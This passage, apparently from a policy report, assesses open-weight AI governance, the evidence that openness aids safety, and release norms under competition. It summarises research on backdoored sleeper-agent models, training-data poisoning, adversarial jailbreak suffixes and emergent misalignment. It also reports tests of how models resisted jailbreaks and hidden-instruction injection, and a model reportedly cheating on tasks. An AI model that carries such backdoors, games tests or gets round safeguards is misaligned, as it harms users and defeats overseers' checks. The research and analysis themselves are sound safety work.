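| 6 | Allow them, but encourage people to avoid AI | 276–133 | 130–210 |
| 7 | Allow AI as an aid, but accept none of its output | 213–192 | 139–251 |
| 8 | Discourage AI because of its effect on the climate | 225–176 | 154–244 |

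The tally from Debian (2026) shows 425 votes, from an electorate of 1,045 developers.

If each person had voted for only one option, similar proposals might have split their supporters and let a less popular option win. Ranking also let people accept a compromise while showing that they preferred other options. Raphaël Hertzog, a Debian developer, would have made language models disappear if he could. In *Debian's General Resolution on AI and LLM*, Hertzog (2026) explains that he nevertheless ranked two permissive options first because he wanted a clear answer and thought a ban would put off new contributors. He ranked the eventual winner fifth, above "None of the above" and all the options he considered bans.

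The disagreement continued after the vote settled the rule. *Debian AI Vote has Divided the Community* (Prakash, 2026) reports that Antoine Le Gonidec, who had sponsored four of the more restrictive options, left the project. Other free-software projects have chosen differently. GCC, a widely used compiler, rejects AI-generated code, while the Linux kernel accepts it if contributors label it.

The winning rule is also hard to enforce. Contributors must review and test what a model writes, keep confidential material away from outside AI services, and discuss large automated changes beforehand. But Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* that Debian added no new check, and that a reviewer cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote a change. A ban would have had the same problem. According to the text of option 1, enforcement could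 be difficult and would rely on members' good faith.

Debian could settle the matter because it has a list of members, a constitution and a vote that binds its leaders. BigScience's questionnaire on its charter is the closest equivalent among the model projects, but a company kept the final say in that project. Debian's decision also took few resources to carry out, since nobody needed a supercomputer.

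### What shared control achieved and what it cost

Sharing control helped most with how the projects handled data. BigScience's volunteers could choose languages deliberately instead of taking whichever were most common on the web. BigCode let programmers have their code excluded from the training data. It also paid 1,399 people to label personal information in code, which it used to train a program to find and mask names, passwords and similar details. A company could have done all this without sharing control, but both projects had working groups assigned to raise such questions before training began.

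There is much less evidence that shared control made projects more careful about dangerous abilities. Linåker and colleagues called it "striking" that their interviewees hardly discussed responsible AI or safety, apart from copyright and data licensing. This is partly because the researchers asked about collaboration, motives and governance. Still, developers who gave their communities an important role in safety decisions would probably have mentioned it when asked how they governed their projects.

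BigScience and BigCode never seem to have had to decide whether to withhold a finished model that might be dangerous. Their members had joined to publish something, and a decision not to release it would have disappointed many of them.

The drawbacks of sharing control are clearer. A representative of EleutherAI who commented on BigScience called committees "very inefficient" and thought they produced compromise more than agreement. BigScience never became a legal entity, so it had no way to pay contributors or buy licences for data. Staying informal let employees of technology companies take part without lengthy approval from their managers, but the work depended on volunteers' spare time. Many of the 24 people who answered a closing survey wanted more steering and funding.

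Shared control can also make it unclear who is accountable. *Stronger Together* presents the BigScience charter as a way for all contributors to hold responsibility collectively. That would be of little use to someone harmed by BLOOM, because a thousand volunteers cannot answer a complaint or repair a model. In practice, that person would have to go to Hugging Face. BigCode handled this better by naming its steering committee and publishing an address for complaints about its data. Ai2 and the Swiss institutions are even easier to hold accountable, partly because fewer people make their decisions.

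### How close these projects have come to the frontier

No project with broadly shared control has trained a model near the current frontier. BLOOM came closest in size, with 176 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-3, but it appeared two years after GPT-3. In 2023, StarCoder matched or beat an early OpenAI coding model on several tests, but that model was specialised and OpenAI had already surpassed it. Apertus has at most 70 billion parameters, and The Decoder's *Swiss AI Initiative introduces a open language model focused on transparency* reports that its makers did not aim to compete with leading companies' budgets.

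Money explains much of the gap. Training StarCoder's base model took 320,256 GPU hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU hour, that would cost just under $1 million, compared with the hundreds of millions that companies spend on a leading model. A government could pay for a much larger run on a public supercomputer, but it would probably want a say in the result.

A model can be useful without being at the frontier. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* reports that Current AI, which builds open-source AI products, chose Apertus for a chatbot after an independent evaluation of models' data origins, openness, governance and command of languages.

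Communities that want a stronger model can start from a company's weights. The Polish foundation SpeakLeash built its Bielik models on a Mistral model, and AI Singapore adapted Llama and Google's Gemma to South-East Asian languages. Both saved the cost of the original training but had to accept the data the companies had chosen.

A company could also share only one decision, as BigCode did when it let programmers withdraw their code. It could let an outside panel veto publishing the weights without giving the panel control over the company's chips or research. The panel would need access to the test results and a veto that the company could not revoke. In the company-led projects that Linåker and colleagues studied, the companies kept the final say.

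## Judging whether openness has made AI safer and more accountable

Companies can let the public examine a model while keeping the final say over it, and many argue that this openness makes AI safer and more accountable. For that to be true, outsiders have to find faults and somebody has to fix them. Safety researchers also have to learn things they could not learn from a closed model, defenders have to gain more than attackers, and someone has to answer for the harm a model causes. There is good evidence that openness helps people find faults and do research. The evidence on the other conditions is weaker, and some of it contradicts the companies' claim.

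### Finding faults in published data and weights

The best-known fault that openness revealed was in LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to captioned images on the web. LAION, a German non-profit, published it in March 2022, and Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on parts of it. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory suspected that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse, and looked for them without viewing any. He started with entries that LAION's software had scored as likely unsafe, and ran them through PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. He then searched for images similar to the matches. In December 2023 he reported 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008.

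Thiel could do this because LAION had published the links and the safety scores. Midjourney has not published its image generator's training data, so nobody outside the company can run the same search. But the links had been public for 21 months by then, even though Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe had reported in 2021 that a smaller predecessor contained pornography and images of rape. Openness had also spread the problem, because anyone who had downloaded the images from the full list probably possessed illegal material without knowing it.

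Outsiders can also check a developer's claims if they have the weights. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers, so it did not need access to Z.ai's service. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) confirms two of the company's published scores but disputes its account of the model's programming ability. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests. CAISI had the model rewrite programs in another language, using a private test that it could not have seen in training. GLM-5.2 passed 41.7% of the hidden checks and Opus 4.8 passed 60.7%. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 significantly below even the older Opus 4.6.

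In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote less secure code when a request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. In CrowdStrike's tests, the share of programs with serious security flaws rose from 19% to 27.2%. CrowdStrike ran the weights itself, so it could rule out filters on DeepSeek's own service as the cause. It could only guess at the actual cause because DeepSeek had not published the training data.

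### How far "many eyes" carries over from software

Eric Raymond, a co-founder of the Open Source Initiative, argued in the 1990s that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that the more people who can read a program, the sooner one of them will understand a fault in it. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with more than 270 signatories, applies the same reasoning to models. Two famous failures in free software show what the argument depends on.

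Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, open-source software that encrypts traffic for much of the web. It let attackers read up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory at a time, which might include passwords or encryption keys. OpenSSL's developers released the faulty code in March 2012, and nobody reported the flaw until April 2014. Anyone could have read the code, but few people had a reason to. The project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Technology companies pledged millions of dollars for such projects only after the flaw became public.

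Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years becoming a trusted maintainer of xz, a compression program, and then, in February 2024, added a backdoor that could have opened a vast number of Linux servers to an attacker. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it about five weeks later because logins on a test machine were taking half a second too long. He could trace the delay because he had the source code. Most servers had not yet installed the new version.

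The xz case fits Raymond's argument better than Heartbleed does, but the way Jia Tan hid the backdoor is a bad sign for AI. Most of it was in files that looked like corrupted test files. Like an open model's weights, these files were public, but people could not tell what they did by reading them.

Researchers have deliberately hidden backdoors in models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour. In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simpler backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, making them produce gibberish when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. Someone checking a model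 for backdoors might find such documents in its training data, but with only the weights they would have to guess the phrase.

The many-eyes argument therefore applies fairly well to a model's training code and data, which people can read and search, but much less well to its weights, which people can only test. Most developers publish only the weights.

### Whether the faults get fixed

LAION withdrew its dataset when Thiel published his findings. In August 2024 it released a new version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from Stanford and from child-protection organisations. This was a good repair, and people who had built on the old dataset could use the new one to clean their copies. But it took eight months and did not change models already trained on the old data. Runway, which had published Stable Diffusion 1.5, removed it from Hugging Face at about the same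 time, but other users kept copies available.

Software has a milder version of this problem. When the Heartbleed bug became public, the security researcher Robert Graham scanned the internet and found about 600,000 vulnerable servers. A month later he found 318,000, and a month after that, 309,000. Most people who installed the fix did so in the first month, and about half the servers were still vulnerable after two months.

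Openness allows people other than the developer to fix a model. R1 avoided questions the Chinese government considers sensitive, so in February 2025 the American company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version it had fine-tuned to answer questions on about 300 such topics. Nobody could have done that to a closed model without its developer's help. But the fix reached only people who chose Perplexity's version, whereas OpenAI could replace its flattering version of GPT-4o for everyone within days.

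### Research that needed the weights

Some safety research would have been impossible with closed models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the weights of open models to calculate strings of apparent nonsense that would make a model comply when added to a harmful request. The same strings worked on closed models, including ChatGPT and Google's Bard, though they succeeded only about 2% of the time on Claude 2. The work showed developers of closed models a weakness in their products, but it also gave attackers a method that anyone with an open model could repeat.

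The study of memory in Olmo needed the training data and partly trained copies of the model, not just the final weights. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues resumed training these copies with passages of invented facts added to the data, and measured how likely the model was to complete sentences about those facts correctly. The likelihood jumped each time the model saw a passage and fell as it trained on other text, quickly at first and then more slowly. The model forgot faster when it had seen identical copies of a passage than when it had seen paraphrases. Copies of Olmo that had already trained on more text were no better at learning new facts.

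Those results are useful for safety because they suggest a model may not retain a dangerous fact that appears only once or twice in its training data, which affects how thorough a data filter has to be. The researchers tested models of at most seven billion parameters, though, and larger ones may retain more. They could not have done the experiment on Llama or GLM, whose developers have not published the training data.

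Researchers can discover safety problems in closed models without access to the weights. In 2025 Betley and colleagues discovered "emergent misalignment", in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also starts to praise tyrants and give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. They found it mainly in GPT-4o, through OpenAI's hosted fine-tuning service. Independent researchers needed published weights to look for an explanation, and they used small open models to locate the change inside the network. OpenAI did similar work with its private access to GPT-4o.

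This is the best evidence for openness, but it supports having some good open models more than publishing every new one, because researchers have made many of these discoveries on models well behind the frontier. Research on behaviour that appears only in very capable models is an exception, since it may need the latest weights or private access to them.

### The gap between open and closed models

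When a closed model acquires a dangerous ability, defenders have time to prepare before an open model matches it. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models took four to seven months to match closed models' hacking abilities, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

AISI measured this in two ways. It gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones that require deep expertise. It also had them attack simulated company networks, including one in which a full attack takes 32 steps. CAISI combined several hacking tests in its assessment of GLM-5.2, and Barry, at the research group Epoch AI, later did the same for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

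| Who measured it | Open model | Test | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several tests combined | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Several tests combined | The best at the time | 6–7 months |

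AISI had fewer simulated networks than short tasks and considers the network results weaker evidence. The networks also had no active defenders. AISI also did not try hard to get the most out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match the large jump that closed models had made in April.

The open models were also cheaper. At list prices, a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A criminal with a fixed budget could therefore make more attempts with an open model, which may partly offset its lower skill.

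### What the tests of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 found

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 included some good results. The model refused most of 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, and well-known tricks for getting round refusals often made its answers less detailed. None of 31 published attacks could take control of it through instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries or documents. But it never refused in ten longer exercises in building attacks on the Chrome browser's code, where no criminal purpose was stated. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI did not test a copy retrained to stop refusing, so these results show the minimum help a hostile user could get.

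The test results for GLM-5.3 were more worrying. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model at hacking, and Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic concluded that its weak safeguards significantly increased what criminals could do. *Anthropic报告点名智谱GLM-5.3 称其网络安全能力增强*, an article in the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报, reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected defenders in April. Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to find previously unknown browser flaws and confirmed in an isolated system that an attack using them worked.

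Mythos Preview was no longer the best model by then. In July, UK AISI and CAISI had found that the strongest closed models fully exploited about 20 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. GLM-5.3's success rate was equivalent to about five flaws, assuming Anthropic made ten attempts at each. Although the set-ups may have differed, GLM-5.3 seems to have caught up with Mythos Preview, the closed model that first caused alarm, but not with its successors.

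Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so independent results matter here. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular tested the published weights in 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, which was Irregular's best result for an open model. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code.

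In a separate test, Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in open-source programs. The model drew on memorised code in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, and it repeatedly reproduced such code even when told not to. Closed models also rely on memory in such tests. Developers' scores for finding flaws in well-known programs may therefore exaggerate how well a model would do on code it has never seen.

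In August, Z.ai argued for releasing the model, saying that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools and that a few companies with closed models should not control those tools, according to Baptista and Chen. By mid-September, Z.ai said, 100 security companies had built GLM models into their products or work.

Z.ai can point most concretely to the 2,436 flaws that it and its partners found, but it is less clear who benefited. The Chinese business news site Yicai reports that Z.ai was submitting the flaws to China's national vulnerability databases for disclosure and repair. One of these databases, CNNVD, belongs to a centre run by the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. The ministry could therefore learn of a flaw in foreign software before its maker had fixed it. Z.ai and its partners also found the flaws before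 the public could download GLM-5.3, so the discoveries are evidence that the model is useful to defenders, but not that publishing it helped them. Anthropic can claim a similar benefit from its restricted release of Mythos Preview, which selected defenders used to find more than 10,000 flaws.

### Recorded harm

The testers in those assessments showed what a model could do on their own systems, but did not record anyone using it to harm a victim. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, predicts that criminals will use privately run models to manage teams of hacking agents. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes hackers discussing on Russian-language forums how to get round GLM-5.2's refusals. These discussions are evidence of interest, but not of any actual break-in.

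At least one confirmed attack has used an open-weight language model. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described LameHug, a malicious program that arrived in emails to government officials. It used a copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder on Hugging Face to write the commands for searching the victim's computer and copying documents. The team linked LameHug, with moderate confidence, to a Russian military hacking group. A competent programmer could have written those commands in advance, so the model probably added little.

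Another case was a false alarm. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, which used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to write its attack code, but the program was a prototype by researchers at New York University.

The best-documented attacks using language models involve closed models. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, and that a Chinese state-backed group had used it against about 30 targets. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a case with no outside attacker, in which OpenAI's own agents breached Hugging Face. These cases do not prove that closed models are more dangerous, because misuse of a closed model is easier to detect. Anthropic knew about the attacks because it could read the conversations, and it could then close the accounts. If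 the same people had run GLM-5.3 on their own machines, the victims might never have learned that an AI model was involved.

Image models have the clearest record of harm. People have used modified open-weight models to make child abuse material and sexual deepfakes on a large scale, and the victims are identifiable. The case that openness in these models has made some people less safe therefore rests on harm that has already happened rather than on forecasts.

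### Who answers for harm

Accountability can mean that a developer has to explain itself or that it has to face consequences for harm. Openness does more to make developers explain themselves. After Thiel's report, LAION acknowledged the problem and published a corrected dataset. CAISI was able to contradict Z.ai's account of its own model with evidence that others can partly check. But publishing weights does not oblige a company to explain anything else. DeepSeek and Alibaba both publish weights and have low transparency scores.

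Openness makes it harder to decide who should be held responsible for harm. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. They had records of the conversations, and they knew that OpenAI had trained the model, chosen its safeguards and run the service. If he had used a derivative of an open model at home, the responsible party might have been the original developer, the anonymous person who removed the model's refusals, the site that hosted the copy, or nobody a court could reach.

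Openness makes less difference to accountability when a business runs the model. San Francisco sued the websites that offered sexual deepfakes, and it did not need to know who had trained the underlying models. Closed developers can also be hard to hold responsible, since they control most of the evidence about how their systems behave.

### The industry letter and Amodei's answer

The open letter appeared on 24 July 2026, amid reports that US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Its signatories include Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Hugging Face. Anthropic was the only major AI laboratory that had not signed by 27 July, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, replied in a statement that Anthropic published within days. He and the signatories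 agree on more than the headlines suggested:

| Subject | The signatories' argument | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on strong models cheaply | Agrees |
| Competition | Rivalry lowers prices and spreads the gains | Agrees, at least for some uses |
| Customers' control | Organisations can protect their data and avoid dependence on one supplier | Agrees |
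| Distillation (training one model on another's output) | It is usually legitimate, and the law should target only abuses | Agrees on targeted measures, and wants a crackdown on industrial-scale copying |
| Defence | Defenders need models as capable as the attackers' | Broad access may help attackers more |
| Safeguards | More people can find weaknesses and develop protections | The opposite is at least as likely |
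| Concentration | A few closed models are single points of failure | No direct answer |
| Policy | Avoid premature restrictions, and tie protections to demonstrated harms | Test all sufficiently capable models before release, open or closed |

Amodei's best example of why defence is hard is biology. He worries that a capable model could help someone make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years even if everything went well. The letter's example is hacking, where a defender can use the same model to find a flaw and may be able to fix it in days. Each side has chosen an example that favours its case, though the Heartbleed figures show that even in software many people never install the fix.

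Researchers have found important weaknesses in safeguards by studying open models, which supports the signatories if they mean that openness helps people learn how protections fail. The evidence favours Amodei if they mean that openness helps protect the open models themselves, because fine-tuning can still undo any safeguard that researchers have proposed, and those who publish a better one cannot make criminals use it.

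The main gap in Amodei's statement is that it does not address concentration of power. Anthropic had recently suffered from this problem when Washington pulled its closed model Fable 5 in June. Customers who rely on a downloaded model cannot lose it that way. According to Constantin, Anthropic argued much the same case in June as the signatories did in July. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) reports that Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. However, a model can spread power widely and still be dangerous.

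The most important disagreement is over whether policy should wait for demonstrated harm or require testing before release. Waiting is reasonable for a product that a company can recall, but nobody can recall published weights. Testing before release avoids that problem, but a test can pass a dangerous model or fail a safe one, and someone has to decide what counts as a pass. Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, argues that Amodei's position amounts to a ban on open-weight models. That is too strong for weaker models, which Amodei would exempt, but it could prove right for the most capable ones. A fair test would have to assume that users can remove a model's refusals, so a model with dangerous knowledge might be unable to pass. Amodei answers that developers may find ways to keep such knowledge out of the published weights, for example with modular training, which is still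 at an early stage.

Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers that models run on. Many of the smaller signatories build products on open models and would pay more without them. Google and OpenAI sell closed models, so their signatures are harder to explain by direct profit, though both also publish open models.

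Anthropic makes its money from closed models and loses business when customers choose a cheaper open one. In AISI's tests, tasks that both models reliably solved cost $15.17 each with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. Amodei opposes a ban on Chinese models, which he points out would have protected American companies. But the chip controls he supports would also hold back the Chinese laboratories that publish Anthropic's strongest open rivals. These commercial interests are a reason to give more weight to AISI and CAISI, which do not sell models, though they do not make either side's arguments wrong. Both bodies belong to governments with their own interest in the race with China.

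### Why the net effect is hard to measure

Nobody can observe what 2026 would have been like without Llama, DeepSeek or GLM. Criminals might have used closed models more, or might not have used AI at all. Open models also change what closed developers do. Yicai attributes OpenAI's price cut of about 80% on one of its models in August 2026 to pressure from Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 and other Chinese models. Cheaper closed models help both honest users and criminals, and counting downloads of open models would not capture that effect.

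The harms that worry people most are rare. Suppose open models created a 10% chance of a catastrophe each year, which almost everyone would consider intolerable. There would still be a 73% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of three years passing without one, so a few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that publishing capable models is safe. They are also weak evidence about next year's models, which will be more capable.

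Many arguments mix up different kinds of openness. People defend weights-only releases by citing the benefits of open source, but the LAION discovery and the Olmo study needed published data. Lambert (2026) distinguishes open-weight from open-source models in *Open Language Models*. Most of the worrying test results come from open-weight models such as GLM, while much of the best evidence that openness helps scrutiny comes from open-source models such as Olmo. A study that grouped both as "open" to compare them with "closed" models would produce an average that doesn't accurately describe either kind.

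Better records would reduce the uncertainty. When investigators recover an attacker's software, they could report which model the attacker used, as Ukraine's team did with LameHug. Companies that host open models could publish how often they cut off customers for hacking, and maintainers could record which kind of model found each flaw and how long the fix took. These records would still miss attackers who run a model privately and leave no trace of it.

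## Judging whether release norms hold under competition

Norms about testing and restraint protect people only if developers follow them when a rival could gain by ignoring them. Nearly every developer says it releases models responsibly, so statements of support prove little. Four questions are more useful:

1. Is the norm clear enough for an outsider to see when someone breaks it?
2. Do people follow it when that costs them money, time or attention?
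3. Do people outside the group that proposed it follow it?
4. Does breaking it cost anything?

Connor Leahy's decision to withhold his copy of GPT-2 does well on the third question but less well on the second, because the copy was weak. Z.ai gave something up by delaying GLM-5.3, but the delay does badly on the first question because the company had published no criterion for release.

### What makes people comply

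Courts don't enforce release norms, so people need another reason to comply. The threat of losing a service they depend on works fastest. Civitai, for example, banned models of real people only when it was about to lose its card payment service.

Reputational pressure works on people and companies that care what their critics think, which is why researchers' disapproval of GPT-4chan influenced Hugging Face but hardly affected Yannic Kilcher. Developers also imitate practices that are easy to copy, as when other Chinese developers adopted permissive licences after DeepSeek's success.

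Employees can also put pressure on a company. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military after thousands of its staff protested. In AI research, though, the need to attract staff probably encourages openness more than restraint. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that publishing models earned the company respect and made it attractive to work for. Funders can attach conditions to grants, which matters to universities and to laboratories such as Ai2, but a company as rich as Meta doesn't need grants.

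Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, studied how communities manage shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation without selling them off or handing them to the state. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let villagers send only as many cows to the shared alpine pasture as they could feed over the winter. Neighbours could count each other's cows, and an official could fine anyone who sent too many. *Governing the Commons* (1990) lists eight conditions that Ostrom found long-lasting arrangements like this tended to meet.

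AI developers share something a little like a pasture. They all benefit when publishing weights is legal and rarely causes a disaster, and one reckless release could end that for everyone. The table applies Ostrom's conditions to four groups. One group, the protein designers, is made up of scientists who signed a set of commitments on AI for biology in 2024.

| Condition | Debian | Hugging Face | Leading open-weight developers | Protein designers |
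|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear membership | Yes | Yes, account holders | No | Partly: a list of signatories |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Yes | Partly | Partly: each company writes its own | Yes: each signatory adapts them |
| Members can change the rules | Yes, by vote | No, the company decides | No shared rules to change | Partly: they promise to revise them |
| Monitoring by members or people answerable to them | Partly | Partly, through users' reports | No, though outsiders test models after release | Partly: they promise to report concerns |
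| Penalties that start small and grow | Yes | Yes | No | None stated |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Yes | Partly: staff sometimes negotiate | No | None stated |
| Governments let the group make its own rules | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly |
| Small groups organised within larger ones | Yes | No | No | Partly |

Debian meets nearly all the conditions, but it doesn't train models. The leading developers meet the fewest, and their releases matter most.

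Even a well-organised group of developers would face two problems that Törbel did not. A villager who sent one cow too many did slight damage and could bring it back down the mountain, so a small fine was enough. A developer that publishes dangerous weights cannot recall them, so a penalty that starts small comes too late. The villagers also harmed themselves when they overgrazed, whereas many of the people harmed by open models, such as women depicted in sexual deepfakes, have no part in the communities that make the rules. Those communities could therefore govern themselves well and still agree on something that is bad for outsiders.

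### The unilateralist's curse

Even a well-meaning group has a problem if any member can act alone. Suppose several developers have each trained a similar model that would do more harm than good if published. Each tests its model honestly, and most correctly decide to withhold it. The model still becomes public if one developer misjudges the harm, so the most optimistic developer in effect decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) and worked out how quickly it grows with the size of the group.

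In their model, an action such as a release has a true value *V*, which is negative if it does net harm. Each developer estimates *V* with some random error and publishes if the estimate is above zero. If *F*(*x*) is the chance that an error is smaller than *x*, the chance that one developer wrongly publishes a harmful model is *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*). If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* developers does so has the same form as the chance of a leak from a gated download: 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. For a *p* of 5%, this gives:

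| Developers able to publish | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

None of these developers is careless or greedy. Each would make the right decision 19 times out of 20.

The size of *p* depends on how harmful the model is relative to how uncertain the developers are. If their errors follow a normal distribution, a *p* of 5% means that the model's true value is about 1.6 standard deviations below zero. At one standard deviation below zero, *p* rises to 16%, and with four developers the chance of publication is about 50%. At three standard deviations, the chance that at least one of twenty developers will publish is less than 3%. The curse is therefore worst for models whose harm is hard to detect, and better tests reduce it even if no developer becomes more cautious.

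Bostrom and colleagues suggest ways to counter the unilateralist's curse. Developers can share their evidence before deciding whether to publish, though some findings about dangerous abilities are risky to share. A developer can also correct for the curse alone, by assuming that it is the only one that wants to publish and asking what the others may have noticed. Bidders at an auction do something similar when they bid below their own estimate of an item's value, because the winner is usually the person who overestimated most.

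That correction can be surprisingly large. Suppose the true values of possible releases are spread evenly around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and each developer's errors have the same spread. A developer that knows one other could publish should release a model only if it estimates the value above 0.54. With three others, the threshold rises to 1.

The third way is for the group to decide, for example by majority vote, and for members who still disagree to accept the result. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety rules. The pause held until their conference at Asilomar the following February.

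AI developers would find it harder to decide who votes. If only those able to publish a leading model can vote, the vote excludes everyone who thought such a model too dangerous to build, as well as the people it might harm. Bostrom and colleagues also doubt that a member who plans to go ahead whatever the result should have a vote, because only the other members would be giving up any freedom.

### Where the calculation misleads

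Real developers tend to make the same mistakes because they use many of the same tests, read each other's papers and hire each other's staff. If all ten always made the same mistakes, the chance of a wrong release would stay at 5%. If they shared a mistake half the time and judged independently the other half, it would be about 23%, compared with 40% for fully independent errors. Shared errors therefore lower the risk of a wrong release, but when every developer misses the same danger, none can warn the others.

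Developers also differ in how careful they are. If nineteen developers would each wrongly publish a harmful model 1% of the time, and a twentieth would do so 50% of the time, the chance that at least one publishes it is 59%. Halving the error rate of all nineteen careful developers lowers this only to 55%, while halving the careless developer's rate lowers it to 38%. A norm that makes careful developers slightly more careful may therefore reduce the risk much less than one that influences a single careless developer.

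Competition affects *p* as well. A developer that expects a rival to publish a similar model loses users by waiting and may prevent little harm. To make money, some developers might even publish a model they believe is harmful on balance. The calculation leaves out this danger because it is based on the curse, in which everyone acts for the common good.

The opposite mistake, withholding a useful model, is less likely to last when anyone can publish. If each of ten developers would wrongly withhold a good model half the time, all ten would do so only about once in a thousand cases. Too much caution becomes a danger when any one party can block a release. If ten parties must all approve a good model, and each wrongly objects 5% of the time, at least one will block it 40% of the time. Payment companies and hosting platforms already have something close to a veto over some models, so giving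 many more bodies a veto could do a lot of damage.

There is also a historical objection. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. An online essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, observes that people tend to mention the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. Bostrom and colleagues accept that in the past, people who acted alone may have done more good than harm. Their explanation is that most people deferred too much to authority, and the curse worked against that bias.

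That explanation is a poor defence of publishing dangerous models today, because developers who publish weights gain users, recruits and praise, so they have little reason to be too cautious. But the curse does not help anyone decide which models are dangerous, and a company could cite it to discourage competitors from releasing harmless ones.

### What deepfake developers felt responsible for

*Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) draws on the first author's interviews with eleven people involved in an open-source program for making deepfake videos, including programmers, moderators and users. Most interviews lasted about an hour. The program was unusual because its leaders had published a statement against unethical uses, including making videos of people who had not consented.

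The leaders nevertheless felt they could do little to enforce it. They had released the program under the GPL, and one said there were no restrictions on its use because it was free software. Another contributor thought the choice was permanent: "There is no takesies-backsies." This was nearly true in practice, since changing the licence would have required the consent of many anonymous contributors. But the interviewees spoke as if they had had no say in the licence, although the project's leaders had chosen it.

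Freedom 0, the freedom to run a program for any purpose, also affected how interviewees thought about technical safeguards. They had considered a filter to block pornography and a watermark to identify fakes. Many saw no point, because anyone could remove these safeguards from the code, and some thought it wrong to force them on users. One leader feared that a filter would drive people to a copy of the project with no ethical rules or moderators. But another interviewee thought a filter would stop many people, since those who wanted pornography were often not interested in how the program worked.

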